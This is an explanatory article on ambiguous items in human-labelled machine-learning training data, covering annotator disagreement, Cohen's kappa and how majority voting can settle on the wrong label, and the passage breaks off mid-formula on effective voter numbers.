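# Ambiguous categories in human-labelled training data: worker disagreement, majority votes and clarified instructions

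## How training data are labelled, and what makes an item ambiguous

Supervised machine learning trains a model on items paired with answers, called labels. To build a program that recognises dogs, for example, a developer collects photographs, labels each one "dog" or "no dog", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A large share of such labels come from paid workers who label items one by one.

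The requester is the person or organisation that wants the data labelled and decides what counts as correct. Workers ("annotators" in much of the literature) label the data by following instructions ("guidelines"), which consist of text and examples. On a crowdsourcing platform, a website where many strangers take on small paid tasks, the requester writes the instructions and uploads the items. Several workers, typically three or five, label each item without seeing one another's answers. The requester turns those answers into one label by applying a rule, which researchers call aggregation. The simplest rule is majority vote, under which an item is labelled "yes" when three of five workers answer "yes". The requester then trains a model on the items and their resulting labels.

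Requesters pay for several answers to each item because workers make mistakes. A majority vote removes isolated mistakes, such as one worker clicking the wrong button on a photograph, but not mistakes that most of the workers share. In the finished data set, a three-to-two "yes" usually looks the same as a five-to-none "yes".

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, studied this process by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, "Is there a dog in this image?" Mechanical Turk was for many years a standard marketplace for such tasks. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). A photograph of a Labrador is easy to label, but the question leaves unclear whether a wolf, a stuffed toy, a statue, a cartoon or a museum model of an extinct breed counts as a dog. Workers shown one of these images still have to choose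 an answer.

The right answer to a labelling question depends on what the labels are for. A company training a self-driving car cares about animals the car must avoid, so it may well want wolves and foxes labelled "yes", but it has no reason to include cartoons. An online toy shop building a product search wants the stuffed dogs and robot dogs that the car company would exclude. Both could post the same seven-word question, which wouldn't tell workers which of these images to include. The requester's intent is the boundary the requester has in mind, whether or not the instructions state it, and a label is right or wrong only relative to that intent.

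### Ambiguity, difficulty and subjectivity

An item is ambiguous when the instructions leave its label open, so that even an expert could not tell which answer the requester wants. Pradhan and colleagues describe ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the guidelines, so the same image can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. A photograph of a Chihuahua is clear under "Is there a dog in this image?" but ambiguous under "Is there a toy dog in this image?", because "toy dog" is also a name for the small breeds. (The researchers had thought only of children's toys until a worker sent them a Chihuahua.) A change to the instructions can also remove ambiguity. If "count only living animals" is added to the first question, a cartoon beagle is no longer ambiguous, but a wolf still is, because it is alive and the added rule does not exclude it.

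Finding the ambiguous items in a collection therefore requires studying the labelling instructions as well as the items. A data set with no borderline cases under one set of instructions may have many under another.

An item is difficult, rather than ambiguous, when the instructions settle its label but the worker needs knowledge or care to get it right. For example, the requester may have excluded wolves, and the photograph shows an animal that might be a wolf or a husky. A question is subjective when informed people may properly give different answers, as with "Is this dog cute?" The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A zoologist will do better than a passer-by on the wolf and the husky, but not on the cartoon dog, because the requester has not decided whether it counts as a dog. Researchers use these terms more loosely. Pradhan and colleagues themselves at one point call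 the cartoon dog question subjective, although one line from the requester would settle it.

### Accuracy and agreement

Two common ways to judge a batch of labels are accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold labels, the answers that the requester, or an expert acting for the requester, has set as correct. Agreement is how often workers give the same label, whether or not it is correct.

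Requesters care about accuracy, but measuring it requires someone to produce gold labels, and a requester who already had them for every item would not need workers. So requesters often check accuracy on a small sample, or not at all, and use agreement between workers as a stand-in. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains that the instructions are supposed to define a correct label for each item, but there is no reference set to check the labels against, so researchers check whether different people following the same process produce consistent results. Consistency is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

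Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that if different people produce consistently similar labels, they have a similar understanding of the guidelines. That seems right, but their shared understanding may differ from the requester's. Artstein's *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (2012) compares a mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1°C with an infrared one that repeats them to within 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its maker had printed the scale two degrees too high, even though every reading would be wrong.

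According to Artstein, agreement is good evidence of a reliable process only if the workers follow written instructions, work independently and label a sample that represents the whole. They should also come from a well-defined population, so that researchers know which assumptions the workers share before they read the instructions. This last condition is the most relevant to ambiguous items. If all the workers start with the same idea of what a dog is, they will agree about statues of dogs even when the instructions don't mention statues.

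### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the percentage of items that two workers label the same way, can mislead when one label is rare. Artstein gives the example of a text with about 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 belong to the kind of passage the annotators are looking for. Two annotators who each mark 200, with no overlap, still agree on about 98% of the text.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement one would expect by chance if each worker kept to their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but scattered the answers at random. Then

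κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

Suppose two workers answer the dog question for 100 images, with these results:

| | Worker B: yes | Worker B: no |
|---|---|---|
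| **Worker A: yes** | 40 | 15 |
| **Worker A: no** | 15 | 30 |

The two workers give the same answer on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 images, so p_o is 0.70. Each worker answered "yes" 55 times and "no" 45 times. By chance they would both answer "yes" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the images and both answer "no" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which makes p_e 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39, which means that the workers' agreement is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

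The kappa formula does not use the correct answers. Suppose the requester has gold labels for the 100 images. On each of the 30 disputed images exactly one worker is right, so the two workers average 15 correct answers each on those images. If they are both right on all 70 images where they agree, their average accuracy is 85%. If they are both wrong on all 70, because the agreed "yes" images are statues that the requester wanted out and the agreed "no" images are wolves that the requester wanted in, their average accuracy is 15%. Kappa is 0.39 in both cases. Two workers must agree on a yes-or-no question for both to be right, so disagreement limits their average accuracy, but agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two workers who agree on all 100 images may be right about every one of them or about none.

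Two measures related to kappa are Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two workers, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. The threshold for a good score is partly a convention. According to Artstein, researchers in computational linguistics have mostly settled on 0.8 for reliable labels, though they accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances.

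A single agreement score for a whole data set can hide the items on which people cannot agree. In one study that Artstein describes, four people rated how well an interactive character's replies fitted the questions put to it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set was 0.786, close to the usual threshold. It was 0.794 for the replies in which the character tried to answer, but 0.097, barely above chance, for those in which it dodged the question, which made up about half the data. The overall score stayed high because the raters agreed closely on the attempted answers, most of which they put at the top or bottom of the scale, and because they agreed that evasions generally deserved low marks. They could not reliably tell a better evasion from a worse one. Similarly, a dog data set could get a high score because it contained many Labradors and aeroplanes, which are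 easy to label, even if workers were guessing when they labelled wolves. Artstein recommends reporting agreement separately for each kind of item.

### The expert routine, and what crowd labelling left out

Teams of trained annotators were testing and revising their instructions before crowdsourcing, and they still do. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine for collections of text. The team drafts guidelines that briefly define each category. At least two experts then independently label the same sample, perhaps 40 to 50 articles, and the team calculates kappa. The experts review their disagreements together to find vague or missing definitions, and the team revises the guidelines, sometimes merging or adding categories. The same experts then label again using the new version. In the authors' experience, two rounds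 are usually enough, but they recommend continuing until agreement is satisfactory, with a kappa of 0.8 as the general minimum. They also advise including an "I don't know" label from the start, because without one annotators have to force unclear items into a category, and the team never learns that those items were unclear.

*The Query of Everything*, by Griffitt and Strassel, describes a project at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania that produces language data for research. Assessors judged whether passages retrieved by a search system were relevant to a query, and a trial run revealed that they were applying different standards of strictness. One query asked how the euro financial crisis had influenced China, and one retrieved passage described the crisis and its effects on "the Asian economies" without mentioning China. A strict assessor would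 reject the passage and a generous one would accept it because China is an Asian economy, though both had read it correctly. The consortium revised its guidelines and training to tell assessors to lean towards generosity, so the passage counts as relevant. It could also have chosen strictness, and the trial run let the consortium choose before the main work began.

This routine can miss mistakes that annotators share, because the team returns to the guidelines when annotators disagree. The OntoNotes team, which built a large collection of text with expert labels for word meanings, checked agreement on 50-sentence samples and revised the sense definitions whenever agreement fell below 90%. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in *OntoNotes*, still searched the collection for cases where the annotators "agree but are wrong", and noted that nobody had yet worked out how to find such cases automatically.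 Experts who talk to the requester, or who are the requester, have some protection because a shared misreading may come up in conversation.

Cheap crowd labelling kept the independent judgements but dropped most of the conversation. In the typical arrangement that Pradhan and colleagues describe, the requester sees only the submitted labels and knows little about what puzzled the workers. One reason is that discussion rounds are expensive, since they take time from people who must be both trusted and available. Another is that full instructions are hard to write in advance. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observe in *Revolt* that comprehensive guidelines are often prohibitive to create even for seemingly simple concepts. For example, a requester may not think about wax sculptures until one appears in the data. Requesters can run a trial round, and common advice is to label some of the data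 themselves before launching a task, but the basic pipeline does not require either step.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. Crowdsourcing supplied the workers for 46.7% of tasks in 2018–2021 but 25.0% in 2022–2025, while the share that went to students, experts, hired assistants and similar groups rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Researchers reported an explicit majority vote for only 12.0% of the later tasks. They stated no method for resolving disagreements in about three quarters, though that figure includes tasks with one worker per item and tasks where they averaged the ratings.

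The papers report who did the labelling more often than they report the instructions those people were given. They give the source of the workers for 90.4% of tasks and mention some form of training for 18.7%. Guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the labelling are available for 34.1%. The papers report no agreement measure for 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks, in some cases because only one person labelled each item. The share of tasks with released guidelines roughly doubled, from 20.1% in the earlier period to 39.8% in the later one. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that a practice missing from a paper may still have taken place, and their sample covers published research, not commercial labelling. Still, a reader who cannot see the instructions cannot tell an ambiguous item from a difficult one, or know which boundary the workers were asked to draw.

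The survey was itself a labelling task, and its coders also disagreed. To check the language model, the team first coded 72 tasks by hand, with two people on each. One item was whether a paper had released its guidelines. Coders were told to answer "yes" only if someone could realistically repeat the annotation from the materials provided. They agreed on this item 66.2% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.328.

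## Why workers disagree on borderline items

When two workers label the same photograph differently, the requester cannot tell why from the labels alone. One worker may have clicked the wrong button or mistaken a wolf for a husky. Or both may have recognised the wolf but disagreed about whether wolves count as dogs.

A requester who misjudges why workers disagree will choose the wrong remedy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and others (2025) that annotation managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors and respond by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators, who then go unpaid. If the instructions were unclear, the replacement annotators will disagree in the same way. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about screening workers in advance, which doesn't fill gaps in the guidelines and can lead requesters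 to reject honest work.

Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems into five sources: ambiguity, subjectivity, error, impossibility and identity. An error occurs when the annotator does not follow the instructions. Impossibility means that the item contains too little information to settle the label. Identity covers labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as AI-generated answers in a study of human preferences. The list has no separate place for workers who follow the instructions but know too little, or for workers whose standards shift over time, though both matter.

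### Slips and missing knowledge

A slip is a mistake that the worker would correct on a second look. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described good-faith errors like this, and several blamed fatigue. Slips can happen anywhere in the data. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question about easy images, and each slips on 5% of them, independently of the others. All five will agree on about 77% of the images, one will dissent on about 20%, and they will split three to two on only about 2%. So if workers split three to two on half the statues in a collection but hardly ever on the Labradors, slips are not the reason.

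Some annotators repeat the same errors. A few interviewees described annotators who judged the sentiment of a text from keywords instead of reading it. An annotator who does this will consistently mark "terribly good" as negative.

Missing knowledge also causes repeatable errors, which are concentrated among novices, while experts mostly agree with one another. But a requester can see this pattern only if the workers include both novices and experts, because novices who all make the same mistake will agree on the wrong label.

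Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty found examples of this in FrameNet, a language resource in which experts assign words to "frames", categories of meaning such as "killing" or "food". In *Capturing Ambiguity in Crowdsourcing Frame Disambiguation* (2018), they took 433 sentences that experts had already labelled, highlighted one word in each, and asked 15 Mechanical Turk workers per sentence to select every frame that fitted. Workers saw a definition of each frame and could open example sentences. The researchers gave each frame a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of workers who selected it, with more weight on workers who tended to agree with the rest.

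For a sentence beginning "Shops aimed at the tourist market", the expert chose the frame "purpose", which scored only 0.288 among the workers. They preferred "aiming", at 0.808, although FrameNet uses that frame only for pointing an instrument at a target. The workers could see the definition, but the frame's name probably misled them because it matched the word "aimed" in the sentence. Without the expert's label, a requester would have had no reason to doubt their answer.

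### Items that leave out what the worker needs

In another of the 433 sentences, an investigation "has been stymied". The workers chose "criminal investigation", with a score of 0.898, and the expert chose the more general "scrutiny". The sentence doesn't specify whether the investigation was criminal. In some versions of the expert task, annotators could see the whole document, so the experts may have known more about the case. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest showing workers the sentences before and after.

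Harvey and colleagues separate impossibility from ambiguity because rewriting the instructions won't help with an impossible item. A photograph too blurred to show whether an animal is a dog or a fox stays unusable however carefully the requester defines "dog". This kind of disagreement depends on the individual item. Dumitrache and colleagues compared three sentences containing forms of the word "construct". Agreement among the workers was 0.711 when the object being built was a temple and 0.542 when it was a road bump. It fell to 0.351 for a sentence that listed wood, brick and bronze without naming the object, so workers could reasonably picture a building, a manufactured article or a work of art.

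### Unstated boundaries

Even when an item contains all the information workers need, they have to decide for themselves where a category ends if the instructions don't say. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling data for automated driving. One project asked annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians. According to a researcher who took part in the study, the guidelines did not strictly define the word, and annotators interpreted it in different ways. The researcher said it was unclear, for example, whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Another expert's team had used a list of object types from the United States that did not include trams, which leaves an annotator in a European city to decide how to label one.

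Longer guidelines do not easily resolve disagreement, because workers may not read them in full. One perception expert at an annotation company argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the rules. If nobody reads the rule for a borderline case, the effect is much the same as having no rule, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which was the problem.

Annotators could sometimes infer the boundary if they knew what the labels were for, as with the car company and the toy shop. But the experts told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often do not know the purpose. Requirements pass from the carmaker through suppliers, and may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. A machine-learning expert recalled annotators saying they could do better work if they knew what model the data would train. These accounts from engineers, quality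 specialists and researchers establish that the problems recur across companies, but do not measure how many labels are wrong as a result.

A stable division between workers on one kind of item is the sign of an unstated boundary. Suppose three of five workers count statues of dogs as dogs. The workers will then split three to two on every statue, with the same people on each side, but all five will still agree on the Labradors. Each side is a camp, a group of workers who interpret the category the same way.

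Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, looked for such camps in a task where workers marked entities, such as people and places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets. They clustered workers who gave similar answers and found interpretations that they describe as "divergent, but valid". *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difference to how conservatively or liberally workers read the category definitions. The strict and generous assessors at the Linguistic Data Consortium differed in a similar way, but there a meeting was called to choose between the two readings, and the crowd workers had no such meeting. Kairam and Heer also plotted the expert labels alongside the clusters. No single cluster surrounded the experts in either data set, so a requester could not have recovered the experts' reading by keeping one cluster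 and discarding the others.

Clustering shows which workers answer alike, but not whether a group is wrong. *Explainable Modeling of Annotations in Crowdsourcing* (Nguyen, Lease and Wallace, 2019) also grouped Mechanical Turk workers by patterns in their labels, on a similar task of marking names in text, and presented the patterns as types of labelling error. Workers who leave out place names are in error if the instructions ask for them, but their reading is reasonable if the instructions leave the question open.

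The FrameNet experiment offers some help with that judgement because it lets us compare categories as well as workers. Averaged over the sentences where workers selected each frame, "killing" scored 0.954 and "food" 0.838, but "subjective influence" scored 0.366. Workers struggled to tell "subjective influence" from "objective influence". FrameNet uses the first for vague, general effects and the second for concrete ones, and an ancient culture "influenced by societies in the east" could belong to either. The two definitions nearly overlap, so replacing the workers would not remove the difficulty. Even a clear category has borderline members. "Food" scored 1.0 for bananas but 0.503 for herbs on sale among antiques and flowers.

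Some of the workers' labels differed from the expert's but were still legitimate. For a sentence about "waving hands", the expert chose "gesture" and the workers chose the broader "body movement", which is also true. Dumitrache and colleagues conclude that disagreement can come from the sentence, the category or the task, and they argue against forcing such cases into a single right answer. Their examples are well chosen, but they don't count how often each cause occurs. Their argument is stronger for the sentence about waving hands, which may deserve both labels, than for the "aiming" case, where workers had misread a definition.

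### When the requester is unsure too

Often the requester has no settled boundary to communicate, unlike in the cases so far, where they had one in mind but failed to convey it. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes, for instance as they see more data. Someone sorting pictures of cats may begin confidently, then come across a poster of a cat, then a lion, and revise the category each time. Their earlier labels stay the same unless they go back and change them.

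*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts matched their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so a typical expert changed about 37 of the 200 labels.

Some of those changes must have been slips. To check for something more systematic, the researchers used a chi-square test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. If a person is equally careless in both sessions, about as many labels should move from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". Write b and c for the two counts. With two labels the statistic is

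χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 37 labels changed and they divided 19 to 18, the statistic would be 0.03. If they divided 30 to 7, it would be 14.3, and the natural explanation would be that the person had started to draw the category more narrowly or more widely. (The numbers in this illustration are invented.) Six of the nine experts had changed their labels significantly. Nine people is a small sample, and four weeks is long enough for them to have forgotten a boundary as well as reconsidered it. Still, these were specialists working on their own, with no instructions to misread and no other worker to disagree with.

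If a requester changes their labels as much as the average expert did in that test, a worker who perfectly matched the requester's current idea of the category would score only about 82% against gold labels the requester made a month earlier.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed a tool that let people put doubtful items into named groups, such as "cat poster" or "lions", and later move a whole group into or out of the category. People who used it revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people with an ordinary two-button interface. The extra revisions suggest that people with the ordinary interface also had second thoughts but found it too laborious to act on them.

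Requesters may also have to settle questions they did not foresee. A researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had worked on labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the team was unsure whether an interrupted exchange counted as one remark or three. It chose the longer unit because it expected better agreement. As a result, it could no longer count repetitions, even though hearing a claim five times may affect a listener more than hearing it once. Three of the ten interviewees said they believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for each one.

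### Differing values

Workers may understand a question the same way and still answer it differently because they hold different values, as often happens with "Is this comment offensive?" Harvey and colleagues note that even tasks that sound factual can be subjective, such as identifying a person's skin tone in a photograph.

Differences in values also divide workers into camps, so in a single round of labels they can look just like an unstated boundary. The requester can distinguish the two by clarifying the question. Workers who split over statues don't mind which rule applies and will follow the one they receive, but workers who split over an offensive joke may well still disagree after the requester explains what "offensive" means, because they differ about the joke itself. A sufficiently detailed rule could make their labels match, but the labels would then reflect the rule rather than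 what people find offensive. This is one reason some requesters deliberately keep the disagreement.

Workers may have some idea why they disagree. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers who expected others to disagree with them to say why. The options included a fuzzy definition, missing context, a need for expertise and a "subjective case" that depends on personal taste. Workers could also declare a disputed item irresolvable after discussing it. Whether discussion resolved a disagreement depended partly on the original reason for it, which is some evidence that these categories reflect real differences between disputes.

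### Drift and fatigue

Workers' standards can also change during a long job. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label as three students labelled 3,565 tweets in their mother tongue, Setswana, a southern African language. After training on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

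Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa in which every label is equally likely by chance. The overall figure was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by one convention but doesn't show the decline.

Abdulmumin and colleagues distinguish two problems in these data. The first is the boundary between negative and neutral. Across all pairs of students, one chose "negative" and the other "neutral" 1,448 times. The next most common disagreement, between positive and neutral, occurred 420 times. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and explicitly evaluative language is negative. But Setswana political tweets often express judgement indirectly or ironically. If someone tweets only that a minister has announced a fifth inquiry into the same scandal, the words are factual but the criticism is clear, and the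 rule doesn't specify which should determine the label.

The second problem is that workers become less careful over time. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, especially from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement also dropped most sharply. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. Agreement had almost no relation to the tweets' length or language profile, so harder tweets seem an unlikely explanation for the drop. Speed did not predict agreement either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady.

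The evidence that workers labelled on autopilot is suggestive at best. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished data set would give an average run of about 1.6, so a somewhat more uneven mix of tweets in the later batches could explain part of the rise.

The best predictor of agreement was timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the last. The gaps between labels widened as coursework deadlines and the end of the semester approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label together have similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases. The procedure called for independent work and the software hid the students' answers from one another,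 but students in the same room could still have sometimes talked about the tweets. That would also explain the near-perfect agreement within a minute, and timestamps cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Fatigue and ambiguity can be hard to tell apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues call the negative/neutral confusion stable because it was the largest at every stage, but also report that it intensified in the later batches. The later period contained more tweets (2,000 against 1,565), which would raise the count somewhat. It is also plausible that tired workers lose fine distinctions first, in which case fatigue would show up mainly on borderline items, where it is easy to mistake for ambiguity.

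### Telling the causes apart

A requester can learn a good deal by sorting the disagreements by worker, by kind of item and by date. The next step is to give the same workers a sample of the same items again, after a delay and without their earlier answers. Harvey and colleagues recommend this, along with an option for workers to mark an item as impossible to label. The requester can then add a rule for the disputed kind of item and repeat the exercise. Each cause would lead one to expect a different result:

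| Cause | Same task again, after a delay | After the requester adds a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Most odd answers disappear | Little further change |
| Missing knowledge | Novices repeat their errors | Errors remain until workers learn more |
| Missing information in the item | Guesses change, or workers mark the item as impossible | Disagreement remains until workers see more context |
| Unstated boundary | Camps mostly repeat their answers | Camps merge |
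| Differing values | Camps mostly repeat their answers | Camps tend to persist |
| Drift or fatigue | Labels from late in the job change most | Improvement depends on rest and scheduling |

Harvey and colleagues suggest that relabelling can separate ambiguity from subjectivity. This works if workers guess when the instructions don't cover an item, because their guesses will vary between rounds, but it fails if each worker has a settled private definition. Someone who is sure that statues count as dogs will repeat that answer as consistently as someone who is sure that pugs are cute, and only adding a rule to the instructions will reveal which answer was due to ambiguity and which to subjectivity.

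Nobody has established how long the delay should be. If it is too short, workers remember their answers and look more consistent than they are. If it is too long, their concepts may have changed, as the nine experts' did within four weeks, and the requester will mistake a change of mind for a careless error. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that "your understanding of the construct will change" as you label. There are few examples to learn from. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported checking whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

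If workers can mark an item as impossible, some will do so to skip laborious items, and others never will because they do not notice that the item has other readings. Groups of workers who share a reading are also hard to detect with three workers per item, particularly on a platform where each person labels only a handful of images. Dumitrache and colleagues used 15 workers per sentence because they had found that 10 to 15 gave the most reliable results, but few requesters would pay for that many across a whole data set.

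The most serious gap is with items that all the workers misread in the same way. Nobody disagrees or marks such an item as impossible to label, and the workers give the same answers in a second round.

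## How majority and weighted votes settle on the wrong label

The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem about juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter is right with the same probability, p, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

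For an odd number of workers, n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k workers are right. Take three workers who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such workers the figure is 98.0%. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three workers, 31.7% with five and 26.7% with nine.

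To see why one half is the turning point, imagine adding two workers to a panel of n. They rescue a wrong result if the panel was one vote short and both newcomers are right. They spoil a right result if the panel won by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiled result is

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens exactly when p is below one half. For n = 1 and p = 0.8, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096, which raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. For n = 1 and p = 0.4, it gives 0.24 × (−0.2) = −0.048, which lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%.

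Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin is right half the time, so random carelessness cannot push p, the chance that a worker gives the right label, below one half. A shared reading of unclear instructions can, because it steers workers towards the same wrong answer. For an ambiguous kind of item, p is roughly the share of available workers who agree with the requester about whether it belongs in the category. If 60% of workers count statues as dogs and the requester does not, p is 0.4 for statues, however careful the workers are. Pradhan and colleagues observed majorities failing on dog images for this reason.

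Workers rarely all have the same p, but the theorem still holds if their average accuracy stays safely above one half. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, calculate what share of a crowd must be good workers in the worst case, when everyone else is always wrong. If the good workers are right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, their share must exceed 1/(1 + 2ε). Suppose workers who exclude statues still mislabel one in five of them, so that ε is 0.3, while everyone else counts every statue as a dog. Then more than 62.5% of the crowd must share the requester's reading before extra votes reliably help. A bare majority is too few because its mistakes add to the votes for the wrong label.

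### Clear and ambiguous items in one data set

Real collections mix items on which voting helps with items on which it does harm. Suppose 80% of a data set is clear, with p = 0.95, and 20% is ambiguous, with p = 0.4. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The accuracy of the whole set is the weighted average of the two kinds:

| Workers per item | Majority right on clear items | Majority right on ambiguous items | Whole data set |
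|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 35.2% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 31.7% | 86.3% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 26.7% | 85.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rises and then falls because voting soon leaves few careless errors to correct. Going from one worker to three removes most of the errors on clear items, which raises overall accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, but additional errors on ambiguous items lower it by 1.0 point. Going from three workers to five adds only 0.5 points on clear items and loses 0.7 on ambiguous ones. After that, almost every clear item is already right, while the majority label on ambiguous items keeps getting less accurate. With 17 workers per item, accuracy is back at 84.0%, although the requester has paid for 16 extra labels on every item.

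With a different mix of items, accuracy would peak at a different number of workers. For any mix, as the number of workers grows, accuracy approaches the share of items that most workers label correctly, provided that no item is labelled correctly by exactly half of workers.

The average worker in this example is right 84% of the time, so the requester might put p = 0.84 into Condorcet's formula and expect a majority of nine workers to be right 99.3% of the time. The actual figure is 85.3%. The estimate is too high because the formula needs a separate p for each kind of item, and the average hides the kind for which p is 0.4.

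At p = 0.4, the votes on ambiguous items tend to be split, which might alert a requester who kept the individual answers. Split votes become less common when more workers share the same misreading. If nine in ten workers misread a kind of item, a group of five will all choose the wrong label 59% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the requester draws new workers for each item. If the same nine people label everything and each always labels statues the same way, the majority labels for statues will be either all right or all wrong. The panel then has a 26.7% chance of labelling essentially the whole set correctly and a 73.3% chance of labelling only about 80% of it correctly. The average across possible panels is still 85.3%, but no single data set would have that accuracy. A requester who tested only one panel, and happened to get one that labelled the statues correctly, could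 conclude that the instructions were fine.

### Shared causes and the effective number of voters

Crowd workers usually cannot see one another's answers, but that does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting prevents one vote from influencing another, but votes are still correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and conditions like noise or heat. In a labelling task, the common causes include the wording of the question, any example pictures and the everyday meaning of "dog".

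In the mixed data set above, a worker is wrong on a randomly chosen item 16% of the time. But if one worker is wrong about an item, the next worker has a 46% chance of being wrong too, because the item is then likely to be ambiguous.

One could restore independence by considering each kind of item separately. Among statues alone, one worker's answer doesn't help predict another's. But p is then 0.4, so Condorcet's other assumption, that workers are right more often than not, fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only when one sorts the cases finely, but competence is then no longer plausible.

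A later jury theorem, which the encyclopedia credits to Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for misleading circumstances. As the group grows, its accuracy tends to the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, states the same limit in terms of error. Write S for everything the voters have in common on an item and p(S) for a voter's accuracy given S. If p(S) is never exactly one half,

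limiting error = probability that p(S) is below 1/2

For labelling, this is the chance of drawing an item that most workers misread, which is 20% in the example.

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, accuracy also rises with group size, but the theorem relies on an assumption they call the tendency to competence, which the example in the table violates. Under this assumption, voters' accuracy must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. In the example, 20% of items have p = 0.4 and none has p = 0.6. If at least as many items had p = 0.6, gains on those would offset the losses on the ambiguous ones and accuracy would not fall. Extra votes can therefore make a data set worse when shared misreadings are common and slightly favourable items are scarce, and a requester has no general reason to expect the two to balance.

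A related formula gives the effective number of voters. Let γ be the correlation between two workers' being right on the same item. The share of correct votes among n correlated workers varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

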